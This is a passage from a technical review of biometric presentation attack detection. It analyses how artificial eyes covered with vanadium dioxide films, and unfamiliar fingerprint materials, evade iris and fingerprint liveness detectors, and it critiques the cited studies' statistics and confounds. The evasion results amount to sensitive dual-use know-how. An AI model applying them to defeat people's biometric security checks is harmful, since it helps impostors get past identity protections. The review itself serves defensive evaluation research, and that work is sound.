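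IrisTL-PAD scores images on the same scale as D-NetPAD, where higher scores indicate an attack. Jauhari and colleagues counted an image as accepted if it scored at most 0.50 with IrisTL-PAD or 0.40 with D-NetPAD. The table below shows the number of acceptances, counted from their published scores, and D-NetPAD's mean score. Conditions with the same letter had roughly the same layout.

| Layout | Material added | Accepted by IrisTL-PAD | Accepted by D-NetPAD | Mean D-NetPAD score |
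|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 |
| A | Clear films | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.60 |
| A | Coated films | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.52 |
| A | Mixture | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.40 |
| B | Clear films | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.53 |
| B | Coated films | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.48 |
| B | Mixture | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.39 |
| C | Clear films | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.55 |
| C | Coated films | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.65 |
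| C | Mixture | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.46 |
| D | Mixture | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.43 |
| A | Clear plastic | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.52 |

IrisTL-PAD accepted 37 of the 110 images of modified eyes and D-NetPAD accepted 16, for APCERs of 34% and 15%. These averages are a poor guide to the risk from any one condition, because the mixtures in layouts A and B account for 19 of IrisTL-PAD's acceptances and 12 of D-NetPAD's. For the mixture in layout B, the paper's text gives D-NetPAD's acceptance rate as 50%, but its table of scores has six values below 0.40, so the rate should be 60%.

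### Near misses and confident errors

The number of images D-NetPAD accepted depends heavily on the exact threshold. Four of the 16 accepted images have a printed score of exactly 0.40, so the count could fall to 12 under Sharma and Ross's original rule, which accepts only scores below the threshold. The detector would have accepted 38 of the 110 images at a threshold of 0.45 and none at 0.30, since the lowest score for any modified eye was 0.31.

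A lower threshold could catch more artificial eyes, but it would presumably also reject some living ones. Neither paper reports how many living eyes score between 0.30 and 0.40. At 0.40, D-NetPAD rejected four of the 2,963 bona fide images in the earlier test.

IrisTL-PAD made more serious errors. Of the 37 modified eyes it accepted, 17 scored 0.10 or less, well inside the range for bona fide presentations. To catch all 110 images, an operator would have to set the threshold below 0.01, the lowest score in the table. The paper doesn't report IrisTL-PAD's BPCER at 0.50, so we can't tell from its 37 acceptances and D-NetPAD's 16 which detector is better.

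Twelve images got past both detectors, six from each of the two worst conditions. Rejecting any image flagged by either detector would therefore have reduced the APCER to 11% over all modified eyes, but the rate would still have been 60% in those two conditions. It would also reject every genuine user whom either detector rejects.

### Surface pattern or transmission

The published scores suggest at least two causes for the lower scores on modified eyes. Covering the surface of the eye lowered D-NetPAD's scores even without vanadium dioxide. The mean fell from 0.90 for the bare eye to between 0.53 and 0.60 with clear films, and to 0.52 with clear plastic. Of the 110 modified images, 106 scored lower than the lowest-scoring image of a bare eye. In layouts A, B and C, the clear films alone produced 60% to 80% of the drop seen with the mixture.

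Across layouts A, B and C, IrisTL-PAD accepted 8 of 30 images with clear films and 6 of 30 with only coated films. If reduced transmission were the main cause of acceptance, the detector should have accepted images with coated films more often.

However, clear films also change an artifact's optics. Their glossy surfaces can produce highlights, and their edges bend light. The result with clear films suggests that vanadium dioxide isn't the sole cause, but it doesn't rule out optical causes in general. Jauhari and colleagues did not test gloss, refraction and visible edges separately.

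The mixtures of clear and coated film are the best evidence that transmission matters. In layouts A, B and C, D-NetPAD gave the mixture a lower mean score than either kind of film alone. Since clear and coated films have similar edges and surfaces, the coating is the most likely reason for the further drop. It probably made some parts of the eye darker or brighter than their neighbours in near infrared. That would change both the eye's optics and its pattern, because a camera records a pattern only where the light reaching it varies from place to place.

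This effect was not consistent across detectors and layouts. IrisTL-PAD accepted 19 of 20 images of the mixtures in layouts A and B but none of the ten in layout C, although it accepted some layout C images with only one kind of film. Each condition also seems to have been built only once, since the paper describes ten images of an eye per condition and mentions no second copy. Small differences in how much of the iris the films covered could therefore explain some of the differences between conditions, and the paper does not report that coverage.

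Jauhari and colleagues also tried films with a metal coating. These lowered the scores when combined with clear films but did not work as an attack on their own. If that result holds, other materials that transmit less light could have the same effect in a mixture as vanadium dioxide. They call this experiment preliminary and do not report its scores or how many images they used.

Results from Sharma and Ross make it more plausible that clear layers affect D-NetPAD's scores. In their earlier test, the network wrongly rejected four living eyes, three behind clear contact lenses and one behind glasses with glare. Clear material thus seems to have raised the scores of some living eyes, while it lowered those of artificial eyes. Four images are very few, but they are consistent with the network's scores moving towards the middle when an image is unfamiliar.

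Sharma and Ross also added random noise to the test images without changing any artifact. One kind of noise lowered D-NetPAD's TDR at an FDR of 0.2% from 98.58% to 59.19%. Another, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered it to 80.99%. Disturbing an image's texture can therefore be enough to make the network less accurate. These results are only loosely comparable to those with the films, because noise also affects images of living eyes.

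### What heating can show

Heating seems to offer a cleaner test, because it changes a coated film's transmission while the film stays in place. If vanadium dioxide's switch at 68 °C fooled the detectors, images taken above that temperature should score differently from images taken below it. Jauhari and colleagues heated films to 80 °C and found no significant change in the scores. They conclude that the material's response to temperature plays no large part in deceiving the detectors.

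The evidence for this is thin. The text identifies five heated images with high scores, but two show eyes with only clear films, which have no coating to switch. The other three come from layout C. Two show coated films, and D-NetPAD scored both at 0.65, the mean for that condition. The third shows the mixture and scored 0.47, against a mean of 0.46. These scores are consistent with the paper's conclusion, but the text identifies no heated image from either of the two worst conditions and reports no statistical test.

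Even a larger test of this kind would not show that transmission is irrelevant. The coated film is only semi-transparent when cool, so it may already differ from the clear film beside it. If that difference makes the detectors fail, they could fail at both temperatures.

The size of the optical change is also unknown. Jauhari and colleagues rely on published work for how vanadium dioxide behaves and give no transmission measurements for their own films. *Experimental Demonstration of Dynamic Thermal Regulation using Vanadium Dioxide Thin Films* notes that the optical properties of such films depend on how they are grown. Measuring the films' transmission hot and cold, at the wavelengths of the camera's lamps, would show whether heating changed the images enough to count as a test.

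The lighting varied too. The researchers took five images of the bare eyes under the camera's own lamps and five with an extra lamp. D-NetPAD's mean score was 0.94 without the extra lamp and 0.85 with it. One image with a score of 0.66 accounts for much of this difference, but a comparison between heated and unheated films should still keep the lighting the same.

### The authors' explanation

Jauhari and colleagues suggest that the mixture of films interfered with the iris pattern on the artificial eye. They think the coated films hide the pattern and the clear films distort it, making the result unlike anything in the training data. They support this explanation by examining the inner workings of D-NetPAD in two ways.

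Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap of the image regions that most affected the network's output. For bare artificial eyes, the strongest region was near the pupil. For the mixtures in layouts A and B, strong regions were spread across the iris. The authors interpret this as a shift in the network's focus away from the iris pattern, but strong regions throughout the iris do not obviously support that interpretation.

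In Sharma and Ross's earlier heatmaps, the region near the pupil was strongest for living eyes, while the left and right of the iris were strongest for artificial eyes. Activity near the pupil is therefore not a reliable sign that D-NetPAD has recognised an artificial eye. Heatmaps also show only where the network found evidence, not whether that evidence was a change in brightness or a distorted pattern.

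The other method is t-SNE, which places images on a flat map so that those with similar internal features tend to be close together. Images of the modified eyes were widely scattered and lay apart from those of the ordinary artificial eyes. This supports the idea that the modified eyes were new to the network and fell in what open-set theory calls open space.

But novelty alone does not explain the errors, because the map also includes conditions in which D-NetPAD caught every image. The paper's division of the conditions into high and low success is also inconsistent. The mixture in layout C is in the low group, while three other conditions with the same result, one acceptance in ten, are in the high group.

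### How much ten images can show

Ten acceptances out of ten do not establish an error rate of 100%. If the true acceptance rate is p and the images are independent, the probability of ten acceptances is p¹⁰. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the value at which this probability is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/10) = 0.69

The true rate for IrisTL-PAD in that condition could therefore be as low as 69%. For D-NetPAD, six acceptances out of ten give an interval from 26% to 88%. The result for bare eyes, zero out of ten, is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

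However, repeated images of one artifact are not independent. Changing the angle, lamp or person adds some variety, but probably not as much as a new artifact would. If the ten images carried only as much information as two independent ones, the lower limit for IrisTL-PAD would be 0.025^(1/2), or 16%.

The researchers also identified the worst condition after seeing the results for 11 modified conditions, much as an attacker might choose among variants. If the films made no difference, the probability of a split at least as uneven as six acceptances against none in two groups of ten would be about 1.1% by Fisher's exact test. Multiplying by 11 for the number of conditions raises it to 12%, which is weak evidence of an effect. For IrisTL-PAD's ten acceptances against none, the corrected figure is about 0.01%. These calculations assume that the observations are independent.

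D-NetPAD's scores are more convincing than its count of acceptances. The highest score for the mixture in layout A was 0.48 and the lowest for a bare eye was 0.66, so the films clearly changed the scores of the eyes in this experiment. It is much less certain how often a newly made artifact of the same type would cross the threshold.

The two detectors come from the same laboratory, were trained in similar ways and take the same kind of input, a single crop of the whole iris. Other designs might react differently. Jauhari and colleagues suggest detectors that score small patches separately and one-class detectors as possible defences, but they did not test either. They also don't report how many attempts the camera needed to produce each set of ten images.

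The experiment did not test identity matching, which was left to future work. Films that hide or distort the iris pattern could make it harder for an impostor to match a particular person, so the acceptance rates of 100% and 60% are not success rates for impersonation.

### Fine-tuning on 50 images

Jauhari and colleagues then fine-tuned D-NetPAD on 50 of their images. These were all the images from five conditions that the network had already classified correctly: clear films in layouts A and B, coated films in layouts A and C, and clear plastic. The fine-tuned network classified every sample as an attack, including the 60 images from the six modified conditions left out of training.

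The retrained network caught all 40 images of film mixtures, although none of its training images showed a mixture. D-NetPAD had apparently failed to use evidence of an attack that was present in the original images, so it seems that retraining could solve the problem without a new sensor.

That conclusion depends on the BPCER after fine-tuning, which the paper does not report. A detector that rejects everything would also catch all 120 artificial eyes. The description of the fine-tuning mentions only attack images. If the researchers used no bona fide images, the network could have reduced its training error just by raising all its scores.

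The camera is another possible shortcut. D-NetPAD's original training and test images came from other camera models, and all 120 new images show attacks, so a network could learn to classify any image from the new camera as an attack. It would then detect all the remaining artificial eyes but also reject living people photographed with that camera.

Testing the fine-tuned network on the 2,963 bona fide images from the earlier set would show whether it had begun to reject people in general. The researchers would also need images of living eyes taken with the new camera model to find out whether the network had learned to recognise the camera. They could then compare the APCER before and after fine-tuning at the same BPCER, preferably with newly made artifacts and a second detector.

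## Fingerprint materials: measured optical properties and detection of unseen materials

Researchers have tested fingerprint detectors on unfamiliar materials since at least 2010. Singh, Madhun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Unknown Presentation Attack Detection for Fingerprint*, credit Tan and colleagues with the first such tests. New materials raised the error rate by 14% to 55.6%, depending on the fingerprint reader, and the rate fell to an acceptable level once the training data included those materials. Marasco and colleagues later found that errors rose in five detectors when they left gelatin, Play-Doh and silicone out of the training data one at a time.

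These tests did not establish why some unfamiliar materials are harder to detect than others. In *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Chugh and Jain (2018) tried to find out by measuring the materials. Detection varied widely between materials, but the measurements do not show that optical properties were the reason.

### Twelve materials, each withheld in turn

Chugh and Jain used 5,743 bona fide images and 4,912 attack images from one commercial optical reader. They trained 12 copies of the patch-based detector Fingerprint Spoof Buster, leaving one attack material out of each copy's training data, and tested each copy on that material and on 1,000 bona fide images.

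With all 12 materials in the training data, the TDR was 97.20% at an FDR of 0.2%. For materials withheld from training, the TDR averaged 75.24%, so the APCER rose from 2.8% to 24.8%. The table also gives Chugh and Jain's elasticity and moisture classes for each material.

| Withheld material | Images | TDR at 0.2% FDR | Elasticity | Moisture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelatin | 294 | 54.95% | High | Medium |
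| Printed paper | 481 | 55.44% | Low | Low |
| Play-Doh | 715 | 58.42% | Medium | High |
| Silicone | 1,160 | 67.62% | High | High |
| Latex body paint | 176 | 76.35% | Medium | Low |
| Wood glue | 397 | 86.38% | High | Medium |
| Gold Fingers | 295 | 88.22% | Low | Medium |
| Conductive ink on paper | 50 | 90.00% | Low | Low |
| Monster Liquid Latex | 882 | 94.77% | High | Medium |
| 3D universal targets | 40 | 95.00% | Medium | Medium |
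| Transparency film | 137 | 95.83% | Low | Low |
| Dragon Skin (a silicone rubber) | 285 | 97.48% | High | High |

The average of 75.24% weights each material by its number of images, so silicone counts 29 times as much as the 3D targets. The simple mean over the 12 materials is 80.0%.

Each of the 12 copies has its own threshold, which depends on the two or three highest-scoring bona fide images. This could explain some of the variation between materials, though probably not a range as wide as 55% to 97%.

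How hard a material is to detect seems to vary between tests. In earlier tests of the same detector on other images, gelatin was among the easier materials to detect when withheld from training, and wood glue was among the harder ones. Here gelatin is the hardest, and the detector catches 86% of the wood-glue images.

### Four measures of a material

Two of the four measures are optical. Chugh and Jain used one spectrometer to record how strongly each material absorbs light between 200 and 800 nm, from the ultraviolet to the edge of the near infrared. They used another to record each material's infrared spectrum, which is characteristic of its molecules.

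The other two measures are elasticity and moisture, which Chugh and Jain call mechanical properties. They sorted the materials into three classes for each. An elastic artifact deforms more when someone presses it against the glass, which distorts the ridges. The moisture class describes the images as much as the material, because Chugh and Jain inferred it from the contrast of the fingerprint images rather than measuring water content. Moist materials give higher contrast on this reader.

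They then compared every pair of materials. For each optical measure, they computed the Pearson correlation between the two spectra, which is 1 if the spectra rise and fall together and −1 if one rises wherever the other falls. For elasticity and moisture, a pair scored 1 if both materials were in the same class and 0 otherwise. The overall similarity is the plain average:

C_material = (C_uv-vis + C_infrared + C_elasticity + C_moisture) / 4

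A clustering program used these similarities to build a tree. It started with each of the 12 materials in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by the least similar pair of materials, one from each group.

The formula gives all four measures equal weight, so pairs of materials with very different optical similarity can get the same score. Silicone and Dragon Skin are in the same class for both elasticity and moisture, so they would score (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5 even if their spectra were unrelated. Two materials with perfectly correlated spectra but different elasticity and moisture classes would also score 0.5.

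The Pearson correlation also doesn't depend on how much light a material absorbs overall. If one material has absorbances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at three wavelengths and another has 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, their correlation is exactly 1. But on the usual logarithmic scale, the first lets through 79%, 63% and 50% of the light and the second only 32%, 10% and 3%, so a camera would easily tell them apart.

Fingerprint readers also do not detect much of the measured range. A third of the 200 to 800 nm range is ultraviolet, which they do not normally use. The plotted infrared spectra cover 260 to 375 waves per centimetre, or about 27 to 38 micrometres. Ordinary camera sensors respond only up to about 1.1 micrometres, and the experimental short-wave infrared readers described by Singh and colleagues only up to 1.7. The infrared spectra can be used to identify related chemicals, but what they measure cannot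 have affected the images directly.

### Similarity and detection

Several pairs of materials fit the idea that a detector catches an unfamiliar material when it has trained on a similar one. Silicone and Dragon Skin fall in the same cluster, and the detector caught nearly all the Dragon Skin images after training on silicone. Wood glue and gelatin are also close together in the tree, and the detector caught wood glue fairly well when it was withheld from training.

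But the reverse does not hold. When silicone was withheld, the detector caught only 67.62% despite having trained on Dragon Skin. When gelatin was withheld, it caught 54.95% with wood glue in training. The similarity between two materials is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why training on one helps the detector catch the other but not vice versa.

Chugh and Jain explain the asymmetry with a map of image features. They trained a separate network to tell living fingers and all 12 materials apart, then used t-SNE to reduce its 1,024 internal features to three dimensions. On this map, silicone lies between living fingers and Dragon Skin. A simplified one-dimensional example shows why that would matter. Living fingers are at 0, silicone is at 0.8 and Dragon Skin is at 2, and training places the boundary halfway between living fingers and the nearest known material. If the training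 data includes silicone, the boundary is at 0.4 and the detector catches both materials. If silicone is left out, the boundary moves to 1.0 and the detector accepts silicone.

The same map places gelatin, printed paper, Play-Doh and silicone closest to living fingers, and these four materials have the lowest TDRs. Their closeness to living fingers is a plausible explanation for the low TDRs, but the map is based on images, not measured optics. The spectrometer measurements did not include living skin, so they cannot show which artifact absorbs light most like a finger. Casula, Carta and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Interpretability of Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Systems*, that the distances between clusters in t-SNE maps like this one may not reflect the real distances.

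The elasticity and moisture classes alone do not predict detection. Each of the six classes contains a material with a TDR below 60% and another with at least 95%. The eight withheld materials that shared both classes with a material in the training data had a mean TDR of 80.3%, compared with 79.5% for the other four. Twelve materials are too few to rule out a weak effect, and the paper does not report a similar test for the spectra.

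In two more cases, the map does not match the measurements. Latex body paint lies between living fingers and conductive ink on the map, and Monster Liquid Latex lies between living fingers and the 3D targets, which could explain why the detector detected the ink and the targets so easily. But the material tree joins body paint with conductive ink, and Monster Liquid Latex with the 3D targets, only at the last merger. Chugh and Jain suggest that an unmeasured property may connect them.

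The amount of training data is another possible cause. Withholding silicone removed 24% of all attack images from the training set, while withholding Dragon Skin removed 6%. Training on the same number of images each time would separate the effect of the material from that of a smaller training set.

Similarity to known materials is therefore associated with detection in some cases, mostly when Chugh and Jain judge similarity by image features. But the materials differed in chemistry, stiffness, surface and colour at once, and the researchers did not alter any of these properties, so they could not isolate an optical cause.

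### Six representative materials

Chugh and Jain used the map and the tree to choose six materials that they thought covered almost all of the feature space around living fingers: silicone, printed paper, Play-Doh, gelatin, latex body paint and Monster Liquid Latex. A detector trained on these six caught 89.76% of the images of the other six materials, compared with 90.97% for detectors trained on 11 materials. Chugh and Jain conclude that the five additional materials contributed little.

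That may be true, but the comparison is an easy test. The six representative materials include the five that were hardest to detect when withheld, so training on them leaves only easier materials for testing. When Chugh and Jain withheld the six one at a time, the average TDR, weighted by images, was 70.1%. The six also supply 3,708 of the 4,912 attack images, so dropping the others removed at most a quarter of the data. A better test would compare this set with other sets of six on new materials that were not used to choose the six.

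Casula and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea of coverage. They removed parts of a small network's training data and retrained the network. When the original network was fairly accurate, removing attack images that lay far from the others made it miss more attacks with new materials. Removing unusual bona fide images did little harm and sometimes helped. They suggest that isolated attack images contain variations a detector needs to recognise new attacks.

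Chugh and Jain also propose that developers could estimate a detector's performance on a new material by analysing the material, without collecting a large set of images. Later results make this doubtful, because detectors can catch a material in one test and miss it in another.

### The same material with different results

Casula and colleagues report results for four detectors on artifacts made of two silicones absent from the training data. Some artifacts copied the fingers of cooperating people, and others, made of the same silicones, copied prints left on phone screens. One detector had an APCER of 2.8% for the first group and 95.12% for the second. The other three had APCERs of 0.77% to 4.8% for copies from cooperating people and 24.72% to 49.96% for copies from screens.

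The materials were nominally the same in both groups, so their spectra cannot account for most of the difference. The source of the print changes the shape and clarity of the ridges, and it may also affect the artifact's surface. On a second reader, one of the four detectors did worse on the copies from cooperating people, with an APCER of 37.2% compared with 18.42% on the other copies, so the effect of the source also depends on the detector and the reader.

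Fei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, found a similar split when they ran Fingerprint Spoof Buster on the same collection. They trained it on latex and one silicone and tested it on other materials. At an FDR of 1%, it caught 95.56% and 96.76% of the copies from cooperating people on the two readers, but only 63.98% and 13.41% of the copies from screens. Unfamiliar materials were not much of an obstacle with the copies from cooperating people, but both of those used on the second reader were silicones, so the detector had trained on something close to them.

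Detection also depends on the fingerprint reader. In an older collection that had the same three unseen attack types for each reader, Fei and colleagues measured a TDR of 97.79% on one reader and 52.04% on another, again at an FDR of 1%. The training materials for the two readers differed somewhat, so the comparison isn't exact.

Processing the image differently can change the result even when the material and the reader stay the same. Chugh and Jain (2019), in *Fingerprint Spoof Detection*, withheld three materials in turn on another optical reader, which takes ten colour frames in quick succession. They compared a network that processes the whole grey image with Fingerprint Spoof Buster and with a new network that tracks patches across the ten frames. All figures are TDRs at an FDR of 0.2%.

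| Test | Whole image | Fingerprint Spoof Buster | Patches over ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| All materials known | 96.90% | 99.11% | 99.25% |
| Third Degree silicone withheld | 43.83% | 79.20% | 84.50% |
| Gelatin withheld | 50.74% | 76.52% | 82.81% |
| Ecoflex silicone withheld | 77.37% | 89.23% | 91.28% |
| Mean of withheld materials | 57.31% | 81.65% | 86.20% |

The whole-image network and Fingerprint Spoof Buster differ by about two percentage points on known materials but by 24 on withheld ones. Underspecification would produce this pattern. Gelatin again had the lowest TDR with Fingerprint Spoof Buster, which supports the 2018 result rather than the earlier finding that gelatin was easy to detect.

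The ten frames can record changes that a single grey image cannot, such as a living finger turning from pink to pale as pressure on the glass pushes the blood away, or sweat appearing at its pores. Chugh and Jain intended the new network to learn such changes, which would be hard to imitate with a material of fixed colour. But its input also has colour and comes from a smaller area of the finger, so the changes over time may not explain all of the improvement.

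### Newer detectors

The newest methods miss fewer attacks made with unfamiliar materials, but they still miss some. In tests by Fei and colleagues, Fingerprint Spoof Buster caught 68.01% of all attacks in the newer collection at an FDR of 1%, and their network caught 88.91%. On one reader, their network still missed more than a fifth of the screen-derived copies.

Part of the improvement comes from evidence that older detectors did not use. Fei and colleagues tested an earlier network only on the regions of each print that it had made little use of, and its TDR was 4.39%. After they retrained the same network on such regions alone, its TDR rose to 54.68%. In *Fingerprint Spoof Generalization*, Chugh and Jain (2019) added synthetic images to Fingerprint Spoof Buster's training data, and its TDR for gelatin, which was withheld from training, rose from 54.95% to 97.96% at the same FDR. The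 fingerprint reader had therefore recorded a difference between gelatin and living skin that the original detector failed to use.

In one comparison, a much larger training set reduced missed attacks only modestly. Webster and Czajka (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Training for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, trained networks on either 800 or 59,792 images and tested them on the collection with the screen-derived copies. The best ordinary network trained on the smaller set missed 23.1% of attacks and rejected 5.2% of living fingers. The best one trained on the larger set missed 17.9% and rejected 0.5%, a proportionally greater improvement in false rejections than in missed attacks.

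Webster and Czajka set each threshold where the rates of missed attacks and rejected living fingers were equal on validation images drawn from the training collection. On the new test set, the two rates were far apart, and almost all the errors were missed attacks. Guiding a network's attention towards the minutiae during training reduced missed attacks to 9.0%, but the network then rejected 3.6% of living fingers. Its area under the curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was 0.988, compared with 0.989 for the ordinary network. The reduction in missed attacks may therefore come largely from a different balance between the two errors.

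Leave-one-out tests can also be too optimistic. *Mobile Contactless Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Generalizability and Explainability*, which studies photographs of fingers rather than prints from a conventional reader, reports a D-EER below 0.1% for every withheld group but 4.14% on a newly captured database. Withheld artifacts from the same collection often share a camera, setting and maker with the training data. *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) calls performance on unknown materials a persistent challenge and notes that the available datasets concentrate on a few materials and vary in lighting, pressure and moisture.

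### Altered versions of known materials

Most of these tests replace one material with another, but a small experiment in *Fingerprint Spoof Generalization* came closer to altering a known material. Chugh and Jain made eight artifacts each from silicone, latex body paint and a mixture of the two, and took three images of each artifact. Fingerprint Spoof Buster, which was trained on both pure materials, detected all of their images but only 20 of the 24 images (83.33%) of the mixture.

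If the images were independent, there would be about a 1% chance of all four misses falling in the mixture group, but two poor artifacts, photographed three times each, could have produced all four. The result suggests that training on two materials does not guarantee detection of every mixture of them. Mixing changes elasticity and texture as well as colour and transparency, so the result does not show which property was responsible.

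Changing only the pigment would make a cleaner test. The collection in *Fingerprint Spoof Detection* includes 910 presentations of a white modelling material and 308 of a red version, as well as clear and dyed gelatin. Chugh and Jain always withheld all variants of a material from training together, so they never tested a detector on a familiar material in an unfamiliar colour. Training on the white version and testing on the red one would change the visible reflectance while keeping the base material the same. The test would need artifacts with the same ridge patterns in both colours, and measurements of each version's reflectance at the wavelengths the fingerprint reader uses.

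## Iris and face detectors tested on withheld attack types

Iris and face researchers usually withhold a whole attack type from training, while fingerprint researchers withhold a material. Boyd and colleagues did this with seven iris attack types, and the detector that had been best on known attacks missed more than half the images of every withheld type. These error rates are much higher than those for new fingerprint materials, but a new attack type also differs from the known ones in more ways than a new material does.

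### Seven withheld iris types

With all seven types in the training data, D-NetPAD had an APCER of 0.18% and a BPCER of 0.06% at a threshold of 0.4. Combining it with two other detectors lowered these rates to 0.09% and 0.02%. Boyd and colleagues conclude that closed-set iris detection is solved.

They then withheld one type at a time and tested the detectors on that type and on 5,331 bona fide images from a separate source. The table shows how often the combined detector accepted each withheld type. The combined detector's BPCER stayed between 0.39% and 0.54%.

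| Withheld type | Attack images | APCER |
|---|---|---|
| Textured contact lenses | 27,372 | 99.91% |
| Printed pictures of eyes with textured lenses | 1,899 | 99.32% |
| Synthetic irises | 10,000 | about 98% |
| Diseased eyes | 1,537 | 97.14% |
| Paper prints | 16,393 | 85.20% |
| Artificial eyes | 277 | about 59% |
| Eyes photographed after death | 2,259 | 54.85% |

D-NetPAD on its own did better on some attack types, missing about 38% of artificial eyes, about 43% of eyes photographed after death and 75.10% of paper prints. It still missed 99.80% of textured lenses. The 38% and 43% figures are approximate because they were calculated from the detector's BPCER and its share of correct decisions.

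A badly placed threshold could explain part of this. Boyd and colleagues also tried another way of merging the three detectors' scores, which rejected 10% to 18% of bona fide images. It missed only 20.34% of unseen paper prints while rejecting 10.17% of bona fide images, so the scores did help detect prints. For textured lenses, it missed about 84% while rejecting 12.27% of bona fide images. Rejecting 12.27% of all images at random would miss about 88% of the lenses, so the scores were almost useless for recognising them.

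Boyd and colleagues find the failure on lenses understandable because manufacturers design many of them to imitate natural iris texture. They are more worried by the failures on paper prints, which leave traces over large parts of the image, and on images taken after death, some of which show metal instruments holding the eye open.

### What changes with the attack type

The detectors missed textured lenses more often than paper prints, even though a lens covers only part of the living iris with a printed pattern and a paper print replaces the whole eye. A larger optical change may be easier to catch because it makes the image less like a living eye. Boyd and colleagues did not measure reflectance, so differences in shape and texture could also explain the result.

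Some of the withheld types are not artifacts. A diseased eye belongs to a living person who usually isn't trying to deceive anyone, so it is a bona fide presentation under the definitions used here. An APCER of 97.14% on diseased eyes means that the detector accepted nearly all of these patients, which most operators would want. Eyes photographed after death are real tissue. Synthetic irises are computer-generated pictures with no physical surface whose optics could change. Boyd and colleagues class them as injection attacks because an attacker inserts them behind the sensor.

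The remaining four types are lenses, prints, prints of lenses and artificial eyes. The combined detector's miss rates for these types ranged from about 59% to 99.91%, so the overall finding doesn't depend on the doubtful categories.

### Five foundation models as iris detectors

The detectors that Boyd and colleagues tested date from 2020 or earlier, apart from one they designed. Larger networks, such as foundation models, might generalise better. Developers train these models on vast general image collections to produce features that others can reuse for new tasks. In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested five of them as iris detectors: CLIP, EVA02, DINOv2, DINOv3 and OpenVision. CLIP learned by matching pictures to text, EVA02 by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and the DINO models by producing similar features for different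 views of the same image.

Anand and colleagues collected 81,024 near-infrared images, of which 38,940 were bona fide. The attacks were 17,740 textured lenses, 14,167 synthetic irises, 8,415 paper prints and 1,762 diseased eyes. They tested each model in two forms. In the frozen form, they trained only a small classifier on the model's features. In the other, they also adjusted the model slightly by low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

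LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to some of the network's weight matrices:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · B · A

W₀ is the original matrix, A and B are narrow matrices that training adjusts, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the size of the correction. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 8 on 768-by-768 matrices. Each full matrix has 589,824 weights, while A and B together have 2 × 8 × 768 = 12,288, or about 2%. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original network. The correction can change the network's response in at most r independent directions, which limits how far the network can depart from its earlier training.

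Anand and colleagues trained each detector 15 times. Four runs withheld an attack type from training, ten withheld a dataset, and the last run trained on all the near-infrared images and tested on visible-light ones. The table lists the D-EERs for the withheld attack types and for visible light, with the frozen model first and the LoRA version second. Random guessing would give a D-EER of 50%.

| Model | Textured lenses | Paper prints | Synthetic irises | Diseased eyes | Visible light |
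|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.00 / 50.00 | 50.00 / 50.00 | 44.55 / 50.00 | 32.66 / 36.16 | 39.23 / 50.00 |
| EVA02 | 50.00 / 50.28 | 48.09 / 44.61 | 41.72 / 43.32 | 47.54 / 39.37 | 50.00 / 46.58 |
| DINOv2 | 50.00 / 50.00 | 41.15 / 50.00 | 32.47 / 42.83 | 38.97 / 31.21 | 45.58 / 47.13 |
| DINOv3 | 50.00 / 50.00 | 51.68 / 50.00 | 34.82 / 49.74 | 50.00 / 39.26 | 42.27 / 44.04 |
| OpenVision | 50.00 / 50.00 | 44.73 / 50.00 | 41.42 / 50.00 | 43.25 / 39.72 | 18.12 / 47.71 |

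No detector had a D-EER better than chance on unseen textured lenses. The repeated values of exactly 50.00 may be partly an artefact of the calculation. Five of the ten detectors had the same BPCER on lenses whether the APCER was fixed at 5% or 10%, which suggests that many images shared one score. No threshold can separate images with equal scores, so the D-EER becomes a rough estimate. But the detectors also did poorly at a fixed APCER of 5%, where every one rejected at least 84% of bona fide images in the lens test.

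### New datasets are easier than new attack types

The detectors often performed much better on familiar attacks from an unfamiliar dataset. On a withheld Warsaw dataset of bona fide eyes and paper prints, the frozen OpenVision model had a D-EER of 3.10% and DINOv2 with LoRA had a D-EER of 1.79%. Both had trained on prints from other datasets.

The clearest comparison comes from an additional test by Anand and colleagues. They withheld a Notre Dame dataset of living eyes with and without textured lenses from training, first by itself and then together with all textured lenses from the other datasets. The test images were the same both times. With the other lenses in the training data, DINOv3 had a D-EER of 18.07% frozen and 8.33% with LoRA. Without those lenses, the figures were 50.00% and 49.73%. The model's features could therefore separate lenses from bare eyes in these images, but the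 classifier learned to use those features only when it was trained on examples of textured lenses.

The main test on withheld types is harder to interpret, because Anand and colleagues withheld each type along with its "corresponding bona fide samples". For diseased eyes, these were evidently the 282 bona fide images from the same Warsaw disease dataset, since every BPCER they report for that test corresponds to a whole number of images out of 282. If they applied the same rule to paper prints, they removed the bona fide images of two Clarkson University datasets from training but kept the 4,434 images of textured lenses from those datasets. Every remaining image from the two datasets would then show an attack, so a network could learn to associate their cameras with attacks.

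Another result fits this explanation. DINOv3 with LoRA had a D-EER of 50.00% on withheld prints in the main test. When Anand and colleagues withheld all prints and one Clarkson dataset but kept the bona fide images from the others, its D-EER on that dataset's prints was 13.89%, even though withholding the dataset as well should have made the test harder. The main test covered prints from three datasets, so the comparison is not exact, but the 50.00% probably overstates how hard unseen prints are to detect. For lenses, the D-EER was about 50% in both tests.

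### What LoRA changed

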